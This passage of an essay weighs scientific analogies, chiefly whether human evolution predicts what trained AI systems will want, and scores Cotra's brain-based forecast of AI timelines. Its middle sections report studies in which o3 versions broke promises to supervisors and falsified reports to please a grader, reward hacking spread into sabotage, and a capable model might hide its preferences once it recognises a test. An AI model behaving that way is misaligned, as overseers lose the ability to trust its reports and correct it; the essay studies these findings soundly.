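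Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the scientists had used control of grants or journals to keep others out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. After the death, fewer outsiders entered fields where close colleagues could limit access to money or publication. These findings are good evidence that an eminent person can affect which ideas a field explores, because the timing of a death has little to do with the merits of the ideas. They are only indirect evidence about failing analogies, because the study counted papers and citations, not corrected mistakes. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the results to sciences that are organized differently.

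Age also affects what scientists read and try. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* (Packalen and Bhattacharya, 2019) analyzed the text of 20 million biomedical articles and found that younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas, as were teams with a young first author and an experienced last author. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) reports on a study of 12.5 million scholars in which the average age of the works a scientist cites rose by about a month for each year of career. At that rate, someone 30 years into a career cites work that is on average two and a half years older than what a beginner cites, too small a difference to explain delays of decades.

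Planck's principle therefore seems wrong about how scientists respond to strong evidence, but partly right about which questions they pursue before they have it. The guiding analogies also suggest that scientists can change their minds. Thomson gave up caloric and later, as Lord Kelvin, his own vortex atom, and Crick abandoned his own code.

### Differences that are easy to see

When people compare two things, they notice some differences much more easily than others. According to *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025), people compare systems by matching parts that play the same role, and differences between matched parts then "tend to pop out". Most people would quickly mention that a car has four wheels and a motorcycle has two. They are less likely to mention that a car has a spare wheel, because a motorcycle has nothing in that role. In experiments in the 1990s, Gentner and Arthur Markman found that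 people could list more differences between similar things, such as a hotel and a motel, than between unrelated ones, largely because similar things have more parts to match.

A missing counterpart can even look like a discovery. When a feature of the source is linked to the matched parts but has no known counterpart in the target, people tend to guess that the target has it too. Gentner treats this as one of the main ways analogies teach us something new. Physicists reasoning from sound guessed in this way that an ether filled space. People usually check such a guess against what they already know about the target, and at first the ether contradicted very little of that.

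This may explain why it was easy to overlook that Fisher's table of mechanics and economics leaves out kinetic energy and conservation. Checking each row for errors doesn't reveal missing rows. But laboratory experiments mostly use short tasks, whereas scientists who spend years on an analogy have more time to find what is missing.

### What a collection of failures can't show

Hull warns that case studies can't confirm a general claim about science, and that historians' own beliefs influence how they tell each story. Both warnings apply to the table. All nine analogies failed at least in part, so the table can't show how often a sign of trouble is a false alarm. Hindsight also affects the table's dates. Hydrogen's fourth line looks to us like a warning in 1871 because we know Balmer's formula, but to Stoney it was probably one line he hadn't yet placed.

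False alarms can make it better to wait before dropping an analogy. Suppose 20 of 100 guiding analogies are unsound, and a warning sign appears in 90 percent of the unsound ones and 30 percent of the sound ones. Scientists who dropped every analogy with this sign would drop 18 unsound analogies and 24 sound ones. If they waited for a second sign, equally reliable and independent of the first, they would drop about 16 unsound analogies and 7 sound ones. Waiting would be better unless the unsound analogies were doing serious harm in the meantime.

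Lightman and Gingerich defend scientific conservatism on related grounds. Researchers who stay with a framework for a while work it out clearly enough to organize many facts. They may also learn exactly where it fails, as physicists did with the liquid drop model of the nucleus.

### Five questions to ask of an analogy

People can ask the following questions while an analogy is still in use, without knowing whether it is true. Most answers justify restricting the analogy, and fewer justify dropping it.

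1. Does it beat chance? If it does so only in some places, researchers should rely on it only there. If it does no better than chance anywhere, they should drop the claim that made the predictions, but not the whole subject, as many spectroscopists seem to have done after Schuster's test.

2. Do repairs predict anything? A single repair that predicts nothing is no reason to give up. A series of repairs with no confirmed new prediction is a good reason to drop the analogy, especially if a rival is available. Physicists who had abandoned the liquid drop after Gamow's poor fit in 1930 would have missed Heisenberg's repair and, later, a quick explanation of fission.

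3. Was the evidence gathered independently? If not, researchers should suspend the conclusions that rest on it until they have better data. Only contrary results from the better data justify dropping the analogy. An ecologist who rejected everything Clements wrote because of how botanists chose their plots would have lost the idea of succession, which was largely right.

4. Does each necessary feature have a counterpart? If the target lacks something that an inference needs, that inference should go at once, since collecting more data of the same kind won't help. The analogy as a whole should go only if its main use depends on the missing feature. Utility has no conservation law, but economists who had therefore thrown out the theory of the shopper would have lost a useful piece of mathematics that never needed one.

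5. Is it being used within its tested range? If not, its conclusions are conjectures, and people should test them before relying on them. This answer alone never justifies dropping an analogy. Had physicists confined the liquid drop to masses and fission, they would have missed the explanation of the gamma-ray results of 1947.

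## Evolution as a model of AI training

Caloric and the vortex atom have had time to fail. People are still using the comparison between AI training and human evolution, so nobody can judge it with hindsight. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, rely on it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument has four steps:

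1. Natural selection favored those of our ancestors who reproduced most successfully.
2. Humans came to want other things, such as sex, good food and friendship. They invented contraception, which lets them have the sex without the children.
3. AI developers also select by results. They adjust a system until it scores well, without choosing the motives that make it do so.
4. Trained AI systems will therefore want things that their makers did not intend.

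The weak version of the conclusion is that selecting by results can produce a system with unintended aims. One example is enough to establish that, and humans seem to be one. The strong version is that this will happen by default, and that AI systems far more capable than people will pursue those aims at our expense. One example can't show how often something happens, so the strong version depends on how closely AI training resembles evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares need the strong version because the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a prediction. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay from January 2026, accepts the weak version and rejects the strong one.

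### Selection and gradient descent

Most leading AI systems are built around large language models. Each model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model predicts the next word in text from the web. A program measures the error, called the loss, and calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. This method is gradient descent, and each step follows the rule

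new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss.

With a single weight w and a loss of (w − 3)², the slope at w = 0 is −6. A step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.6, the next step moves it to 1.08, and later steps bring it ever closer to 3, where the loss is zero.

Natural selection acts on random mutations without calculating a direction. Mutations become more common when their carriers leave more offspring. In the simplest case, if carriers of a gene leave 1 percent more offspring than non-carriers, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1 percent per generation. At that rate, the gene takes about 460 generations to spread from 1 percent of the population to half.

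A later stage of training, reinforcement learning, looks more like selection. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader (usually a program or another model) scores them, and gradient descent makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. An approach the model never tries can't be rewarded, just as selection can't favor a mutation that never arises. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning works partly by choosing among strategies already in the pretraining data. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which behavior that starts out common becomes more common.

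Reinforcement learning has also grown. According to Lambert's *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026), it now generally uses more computing power than pretraining. The developers of Beam, a recent model, pretrained it on 6,144 chips for under four weeks, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for four weeks, during which the model made more than 100 million attempts.

The table sets evolution beside AI training, as Hesse's method does for any source and target.

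| Source: human evolution | Target: training an AI model | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Traits that helped people reproduce became more common | Behavior that scores well becomes more common | Positive |
| Mutations are random | Gradient descent calculates a direction for every weight | Negative |
| Selection changes genomes, and each brain then learns afresh | Training changes the network itself | Negative |
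| Nobody chose the environment or what counted as success | Developers choose the tasks and the grader | Negative |
| Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness | Models learn about graders and developers from text | Negative |
| Humans came to want things other than reproductive success | Models may come to have aims their makers did not intend | Neutral |

The four differences in the table don't refute the argument on their own. Critics have to show that a difference affects whether selection leads to unintended aims.

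### What natural selection favored

Natural selection is not a person and has no goals, as the January essay points out. That alone does little to weaken the analogy, because we can treat reproductive success as something like a loss function and ask whether humans try to optimize it.

A more serious objection is that fitness measures what selection did and was never a fixed target. *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, illustrates this with dairy farming. Nearly everyone would say that a farmer breeds dairy cows for milk, even though the cows that get to breed are the fit ones. By the same standard, selection trained humans to find food, mates and allies and to avoid disease, all of which humans still want to do.

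Yudkowsky and Soares write that "most humans simply don't care about genetic fitness at all", and that people may care about passing on some of their traits but not their genes. The January essay replies that selection favors passing on traits. If selection favored having more DNA molecules, our cells would probably carry many spare copies of the genome, since these would use very few of the body's resources. They don't, because spare copies in a cell don't produce more people with the trait.

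Defenders of the analogy can give up the idea of a single target and claim only that selection gave humans broad motives, which lead to new behavior when conditions change. People have always feared disease, but only in the twentieth century could that fear help eradicate smallpox. An AI system's aims might also lead to unfamiliar behavior once it had more options. This defends the weak conclusion well, but it makes the strong one harder to support, because without a known target nobody can say how far humans have departed from it.

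### What humans came to want

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that humans are an enormous success by the standard of natural selection, with a score more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. The essay adds that if intelligence usually turned a species against reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilizations that died out for this reason.

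The absence of ruins is weak evidence, since a technological species may be very rare. Several readers also replied that selection favors genes that become more common relative to others, whether or not the population grows. In an invented example, everyone has 1.1 surviving offspring on average before a new gene appears. Carriers of the gene always have 5 percent more offspring than non-carriers, but the gene harms the whole population as it spreads, until non-carriers would have only 0.8 offspring. The gene still takes over, and by then each carrier has 1.05 × 0.8, or 0.84, offspring, so the population shrinks by 16 percent every generation. Selection works normally throughout, so a large population doesn't show that people want what selection favors.

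The essay's defenders answer that selection also acts on groups and species, and that a gene that ruins its species disappears with it. This is true, but selection between species is usually much slower and weaker. The January essay suggests that a stronger urge to reproduce might have left fewer people alive today, by taking time away from the activities that led to agriculture and industry, but nobody has a good way to test this.

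Few people dispute that the human population grew enormously, or that most people don't try to have as many descendants as they can. One reader of the January essay described humans' record at producing babies as far better than chance and far below the optimum. This record is reassuring about AI only if a model's unintended aims would serve its developers as well as human aims have so far served human genes, and the human example gives little reason to count on that.

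### Genomes and trained networks

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objects that evolution and training change different things. Selection changes genomes, which build brains that then learn for a lifetime, and most of what a brain learns dies with it. If a brain makes two adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in the 20 years that selection takes to make one step. Gradient descent adjusts the network itself, and developers can watch and interrupt the process. Pope also thinks that people misread the example of contraception as a trained system behaving differently in a new environment. He argues that a modern human is a new brain that has learned in a new environment, not a Stone Age brain moved into ours.

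The January essay goes further, arguing that a genome probably can't specify a brain that will reliably care about something as abstract as genetic fitness, whatever it experiences while growing up. Selection's failure to produce such brains is therefore unsurprising, and it is little evidence about whether gradient descent can give a network an intended aim. The closest counterpart to a genome is the network's design together with its training settings. Developers aren't trying to give a model its aims through those alone, which would probably fail.

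A defender of the analogy could answer that natural selection influenced people's motives by shaping what brains find rewarding. That suggests comparing AI training with childhood, when built-in rewards such as sweetness and approval gradually produce adult values. Childhood is a closer comparison than evolution, since brains and networks both learn by many small adjustments. But it supports a milder forecast, because adults' values are usually related to what rewarded them as children, even though they don't match it exactly.

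Evolution also provides much less feedback than pretraining. Reproductive success is a very sparse signal, a handful of births at the end of a long chain of behavior, and many different motives could have produced it. In pretraining, a model is corrected on almost every word, which rules out far more of the alternatives. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* adds that a little reinforcement learning on top of pretraining doesn't seem very dangerous. Lambert's figures weaken this reassurance, though not entirely. They show that developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning, but much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, and an attempt that takes thousands of words may receive only a single score.

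### Breeders and their animals

If developers choose both the environment and the test of success, they are more like animal breeders than natural selection. People bred wolves into dogs that are mostly loyal and friendly. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* expects that if we also bred dogs for intelligence, they would stay approximately loyal as they became smarter than us.

The pessimist points to cases where selection produced the wrong trait. When scientists selected insects for small populations, the insects evolved to eat one another's larvae instead of breeding less. When farmers bred from the hens that laid the most eggs in each coop, they got aggressive hens, because a hen can lay more eggs than her neighbors by attacking them. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir remedied this by selecting whole cages instead of single birds. Deaths fell sharply and egg production rose.

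Breeders get roughly what they select for, including any shortcut they failed to foresee, and they can often correct the mistake by changing what they measure. This forecast is more moderate than the strong conclusion, and more useful because developers can use it to decide where to look for problems.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich use domestication to answer a related argument by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who is concerned more with competition among AI systems in the market than with the training of any one system. The biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants leave more descendants than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems meet all three, so Hendrycks expects selection to favor selfish and power-seeking ones. Boudry and Friederich reply that these are only minimal conditions. Engineers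 foresee the effects of many changes, borrow ideas from rival systems and redesign products from scratch, which makes the process less like evolution in the wild. Even ruthless competition can favor docility, as it does among dogs if breeders want docile ones. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that "go feral" and copy themselves without human supervision, because then nobody would be choosing their traits.

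Breeding has limits as an analogy for AI training too. It may understate what developers can do, because breeders can only work with variation that already exists and so could not produce a dog that speaks English. It may also overstate what developers can do, because breeders have always worked with animals that understand much less than people do, and have never had to deal with a dog that behaved well because it had worked out what they were testing.

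### The argument without evolution

Some people who accept the conclusion don't think it depends on evolution. A reader of the January essay argued that we can't tell from a low loss how a network achieves it, so we can't infer from good training results what the network will do in unfamiliar conditions. On this view, evolution is only one piece of evidence for a claim about optimization.

The formulas y = x and y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) both give 1, 2 and 3 when x is 1, 2 and 3, so testing only those values can't tell them apart. When x is 4, the first gives 4 and the second gives 10. Similarly, a trained network can do what was intended on its training data but something else on new data. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a program that learned to run to the right through a video game instead of collecting the coin it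 was rewarded for, and a medical system that learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of signs of pneumonia.

None of the objections about genomes and contraception apply to this general argument, much as Carnot's limit still held after physicists abandoned caloric. But the argument shows only that good scores leave the network's aims uncertain, not that the aims will be bad. Networks seem to favor simple solutions, and sometimes the simplest solution is the intended one. Researchers who examined a network trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, found that it had learned a real method of addition. In the game, however, running to the right was at least as simple as looking for the coin. Whether a powerful AI system would be more like the arithmetic network or the game-playing one is an empirical question.

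### Does direct evidence replace the analogy?

The January essay argues that we now have better evidence about AI training than evolution provides. It makes the point with an example about war casualties. Most wars have caused fewer than a million casualties, which is a reasonable starting point for guessing how many the next war will cause. It would be absurd to apply this to the war between Russia and Ukraine, because even poor estimates from that war are much better evidence than the history of other wars. The essay allows that evolution may have been a reasonable guide in 2005, when no comparable AI systems existed, but today researchers can train a model and see how it behaves in new situations.

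This seems right for claims about existing models. But the strong conclusion concerns systems much more capable than today's, and experiments on current models give only early evidence about those, like a report from the first month of a war. Such a report is still better evidence about the war's total casualties than an average of past wars, if one knows how the war is likely to develop. The experiments are therefore most useful when they show how a model's behavior changes as training continues.

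### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, designed such an experiment to measure reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to see in ordinary use because a reward-seeking model and one that shares the developers' intentions behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

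They separated the two by changing what the model believes. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one way of writing code while another authority prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the preferences. The measure of reward-seeking is

how often the copy writes X when the grader wants X and the other authority doesn't, minus how often it writes X when the preferences are reversed.

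The opposing authority is essential because in early trials, when the documents described only one authority, models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing. A model that began writing code in the grader's favorite style might then have been trying to please the user.

Højmark and colleagues mainly studied four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a single run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They used three harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The six possible pairs of authorities, three styles and two directions gave 36 retrained models for each version of o3. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly against each of the other three authorities. Preferences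 among those three changed comparatively little.

They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds it can't finish the task without it. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

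| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had already broken its promise about 87 percent of the time before it saw any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. They showed that it would mostly stop lying if it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but would continue if only OpenAI's leadership wanted it to stop. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

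There is good evidence that the method measures what it should. Højmark and colleagues trained three other models, each to please one authority, and the method mostly identified the right one, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested the method on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had separately trained to cheat on coding tests. Cheating raised the average gap in the grader's favor from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The main weaknesses are that the trend comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and that the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training.

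The evolution analogy predicted only half of this result. Training did produce an aim that the developers presumably didn't intend. But that aim is very close to what training selected for, whereas humans evolved to want sex and sugar, and for most of history nobody had thought of genetic fitness. A language model has read about graders and can often guess what one will reward. Humans would resemble the late version of o3 only if they studied population genetics and planned their lives to maximize their genetic fitness. Some critics of the analogy did no better, since they expected reinforcement learning to give models habits suited to their training tasks and no general interest in reward.

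### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework that expresses the pressures behind these changes as measurable quantities, and tests it on several models and training setups. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work on many kinds of task, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a simplified mathematical model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

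Training a model on more kinds of task weakens narrow tricks but leaves reward-seeking as effective as before. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts, and a trick works on only one kind of task. If the attempts are spread evenly over 10 kinds, the trick has about 1,000 chances to earn a reward. If they are spread over 1,000 kinds, it has about 10. Working out what the grader rewards can help on all 10,000 attempts in both cases. This is awkward for developers, who often add variety to stop models from learning narrow tricks and who, by Lambert's count, now train models on about a million different environments.

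Van der Weij and colleagues ask what makes a trait spread, much as a population geneticist would. The mathematics of selection seems to be helping research here without requiring the assumption that models will repeat human history. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses selection similarly and examines which motives would lead a model to behave in ways that training favors. Reward-seeking is only one of these motives, and the article describes it as far from certain that any of them will arise.

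### How far a lesson spreads

Other experiments test whether rewarding one kind of behavior changes others. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained models in four games with built-in loopholes, and the models often learned to exploit them. The evolution and breeding analogies both predict this, so the result doesn't help us choose between them.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on some of the company's real coding tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to the tasks, including attempts at sabotage. The bad behavior spread much less if the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable. A model therefore seems to learn different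 lessons from the same reward depending on what the cheating means in context. Natural selection has no counterpart to this, because telling an animal why it is being fed doesn't change what selection does to its descendants.

Good behavior can also spread beyond the situations used in training. In 2026 Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, in realistic situations from health, science and education. The models also improved on several other kinds of tests. Samyani and Jozdien repeated the experiment in *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026), using openly available models and about 51,000 attempts per training run. They got the same main results with GPT-OSS-20B but much weaker ones with other models, perhaps because their training data were not good enough or the newer models had less room to improve.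 In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

These results count against any version of the strong conclusion in which training can't instill an intended trait that carries over to new situations. But they are weaker evidence because Højmark and colleagues showed another way a model can pass such tests. A model that has learned that graders favor honesty will look honest whenever it detects signs of grading. Repeating the invented-documents experiment on models rewarded for good traits could help show whether they learned the traits themselves or only what graders favor.

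### Models that don't exist yet

Biologists who study a disease in mice can check their results in humans, but *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* points out that AI researchers can't do the equivalent, because the dangerous models they want to understand don't exist yet. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* makes a similar point about evolution, arguing that humans would have looked well suited to reproduction as long as they lived in small hunter-gatherer bands.

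Experiments on present models have established the weak conclusion that training can produce unintended aims. The history of contraception is no longer needed to show this, since o3 is a closer example. Experiments can also refute the claim that present methods always fail. They can't establish what would happen with a system far more capable than its makers, because nobody has tested the methods on one. Evolution can't establish that either, because no creature ever understood natural selection and tried to avoid correction while selection was still fast enough to respond. Limiting the analogy to claims about future systems therefore doesn't make it stronger evidence than the experiments.

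Trends are more informative than single results. If the strong conclusion is right, reward-seeking should persist after safety training, and the benefits of rewarding good behavior should fade as models become more capable. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* predicts that the danger will also change with capability. At first, many reward-seeking models might settle for modest rewards and be fairly easy to defend against, but vastly superhuman ones could take control from people.

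The measurement methods may also stop working. The experiment on o3 required the models to believe invented documents, and Højmark and colleagues found no clear signs that the models doubted them. A more capable model might recognize the documents as a test and hide its preference for the grader. The two copies would then behave alike, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the model wasn't seeking reward.

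## The human brain as a measure of the computing AI needs

Unlike the argument from evolution to what AI systems will want, the comparison with the human brain has produced a dated forecast that can be scored. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast when developers could build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used the human brain to estimate how much computation such a system would need, then estimated when growth in usable computation would reach that amount. Her median answer was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. By early 2026 most forecasts of human-level AI ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra's date now looks much too late, but that alone doesn't show that the brain was the wrong thing to measure.

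### Six estimates from biology

Scott Alexander explains Cotra's method in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. If each passes on about one signal a second, and each signal is equivalent to one arithmetic operation, the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The true figure could be a hundred times higher or lower. Cotra assumed that an AI system would need about ten times as many operations a second as the brain.

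That is the computation needed to run a brain-sized model. Training one takes far more, and Cotra estimated how much in six ways, which she called anchors. The lifetime anchor treats growing up as training. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 10²⁴ in 32 years, or roughly a billion seconds. Cotra thought this was much too low and settled on a median of 10²⁸, partly because human inventions are often less efficient than their natural counterparts.

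The evolution anchor adds up the operations performed by every animal that ever had neurons. About 10²⁰ animals alive at a time, each performing 10⁵ operations a second (roughly as many as a nematode worm), would perform 10⁴¹ operations over 10¹⁶ seconds. People have used this figure as an upper limit, but *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that it leaves out the animals' environment, which anyone rerunning evolution on a computer would also have to simulate.

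Three more anchors start from a neural network as powerful as the brain and use trends in machine learning to estimate how much training it would need. They differ in their horizon, roughly how long a model must work before anyone can tell whether it is doing well. The last anchor assumes a model with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022), Cotra gave the three network anchors 65 percent of the weight and the other three 25 percent. She reserved 10 percent for the possibility that all six were much too low.

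### Twelve factors of ten

Training the language model GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ operations, and Cotra's middle estimates were about twelve factors of ten higher. If usable computation grows by the same factor every year, the wait is

years = log(computation needed ÷ computation available) ÷ log(yearly growth factor).

Alexander scored the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He measured effective computation, the number of physical operations multiplied by the gain in efficiency from newer algorithms. By his figures it grew about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra had expected about 3.6-fold. An increase of twelve factors of ten would take 21.6 years at Cotra's rate (12 ÷ 0.556) and 11.7 years at Alexander's (12 ÷ 1.029).

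Cotra came close on spending and on the price of computation, but she greatly underestimated progress in algorithms. She expected them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and they became 3 times as efficient. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match an early program called AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimize something that nobody has built yet. Later research suggested that she should have assumed faster progress instead, because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with little left to improve, and algorithms improve faster on hard tasks. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other input to her forecast.

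The figure of 3.6 needs some care, because Alexander also gives it as the actual growth in physical computation alone. For the years after 2025, Epoch AI lists the assumptions that prices halve about every 2.5 years, efficiency doubles every two to three years and spending doubles every two years. Together, these imply growth of only about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, twelve factors of ten take about 30 years, which fits Cotra's median better.

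Cotra also put a ceiling on algorithmic progress. A commenter quotes the ceilings in Eliezer Yudkowsky's discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. For the short-horizon anchor, Cotra assumed that algorithms could never become more than about a hundred times as efficient as they were in 2020. If efficiency tripled every year, they would reach that limit in just over four years. Correcting the growth rate but not the ceilings would therefore have helped less than the simple calculation suggests.

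### Why the date doesn't test the brain

The table applies both of Alexander's growth rates to each anchor, starting from 10²³ operations in 2020 and ignoring the ceilings. The medians are those Epoch AI reports.

| Anchor | Operations needed | Years after 2020 at 3.6-fold | Years after 2020 at 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 9 | 5 |
| Network, short horizon | 10³² | 16 | 9 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 18 | 10 |
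| Network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 21 | 11 |
| Network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 25 | 14 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 32 | 17 |

Biology supplies only the second column, and correcting the growth rate doesn't change that column. At the faster rate, a tenfold error in an anchor moves the date by less than a year. The short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors differ by a factor of 300, but all give dates between 2029 and 2031. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, we won't be able to tell from the date which anchor was right, or whether any was right for the reason Cotra gave.

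Only the lifetime anchor has been even roughly tested. In February 2025 Grok-3 became the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. That is a hundred times the raw estimate for a human brain growing to adulthood, yet Grok-3 did not have an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution. At 10.7-fold growth, effective computation would have passed even Cotra's adjusted figure of 10²⁸ at about the same time. This counts against the anchor, but Cotra had given it only 5 percent of the weight.

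An older forecast was right about the growth of computing but wrong about when AI would arrive. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second, predicted that supercomputers would match it by about 2010, and expected human-level AI around then. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, according to Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), but human-level AI did not arrive. The error therefore had to lie in the comparison with the brain, or in the assumption that people would soon know how to use a computer that powerful. Cotra fixed part of this by adding the computation needed for training, but her own error about growth now makes it hard to tell whether the revised comparison is any good.

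A correct date would not have settled the matter either, because errors can cancel. Reaching 10³⁵ operations at 10.7-fold growth takes just under 12 years, and so does reaching 10²⁹ at 3.3-fold growth.

Some evidence suggests that the anchors were too high. Alexander relied on *Takeoff speeds update*, John Crox's 2025 recalculation of a model that Tom Davidson had built on Cotra's work. In Davidson's model, AI automated the whole economy in about 2040. Crox found that faster growth alone moved this date to late 2034. Lowering the computation needed from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³² alone moved it to 2032, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028. About half of the change came from lowering the computation requirement, which had been in the upper part of Cotra's range, although Alexander attributes the earlier date to better figures for growth.

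Crox based his lower estimate of the requirement on existing AI systems. He guessed that systems from late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, and estimated that automating all of the tasks would take about 200,000 times as much effective computation. He admits that the 2.5 percent figure is hard to support with data. His result is a reason to suspect that the anchors are too high, but it can't show by how much.

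### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky's main objection would apply even if Cotra had forecast growth perfectly. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody thinks AI should have arrived once computers could draw 20 watts, because chips and neurons clearly use energy in different ways. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently. In his view, comparing their computation seems more reasonable than comparing their power use only because we know so little about how brains compute.

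Yudkowsky also expected an estimate based on today's methods to be probably too high, because researchers keep learning more about building AI and look for methods that need less computation. As a check, he applied Cotra's assumption about algorithms to the past. If efficiency had doubled only every two or three years, someone using the methods of 2006 could have matched the Go program AlphaGo with just 8 to 16 times its computing power. He found this incredible, since those methods came from before the rise of deep learning. This part of the critique has aged best, because the assumption about algorithms turned out to be the most wrong of Cotra's inputs.

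Alexander had made fun of the method himself. In his 2022 review, he imagines a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that people will too, once they build ships as big as the Moon. The scientist is wrong because the Moon's size has nothing to do with its motion. Computation is more relevant to AI than size is to space travel, since AI systems improve fairly predictably when developers train them with more of it. But that regularity doesn't establish how much computation is enough, or that a brain's operations and a computer's are roughly equivalent.

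Alexander's partial defense assumed that natural and artificial things usually differ in efficiency by no more than a few orders of magnitude, and that computation reliably drives progress. Granting both assumptions, he wrote that Cotra's report had changed his mind by more than "literally zero". By 2026 he thought events had supported the second assumption, and that the new approach to AI Yudkowsky expected had not appeared. He also thought the middle anchors fit how far AI still seemed to have to go, though he acknowledged that this might be luck.

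Critics replied in 2026 that the new approach had appeared. Since about 2024, developers have got much better results by letting a model compute for longer while it answers, and Cotra's estimates cover only training. Alexander considers this change too small to count on a scale of twelve factors of ten. The critics also rejected his point that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. They argued that if a method produces an absurd estimate from the computation of nematodes, people should trust its less absurd estimates less too. This is a fair criticism of averaging, but keeping only the middle anchor barely changes the forecast.

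The model's flexibility is a more serious problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who regards his work as building on Cotra's, put his own numbers into her spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky argued that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, people are starting from an intuition and then looking for numbers to match. Kokotajlo answered that working through the model had changed his intuitions. Both may be right. The spreadsheet did little to settle the date, but people could use it to see which inputs they disagreed about.

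### From brains to measured tasks

Recent forecasters still use effective computation but estimate how much of it AI needs in other ways. The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than give up. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project estimates the computation required from time horizons measured by the research group METR. A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete by how long they would take a human expert.

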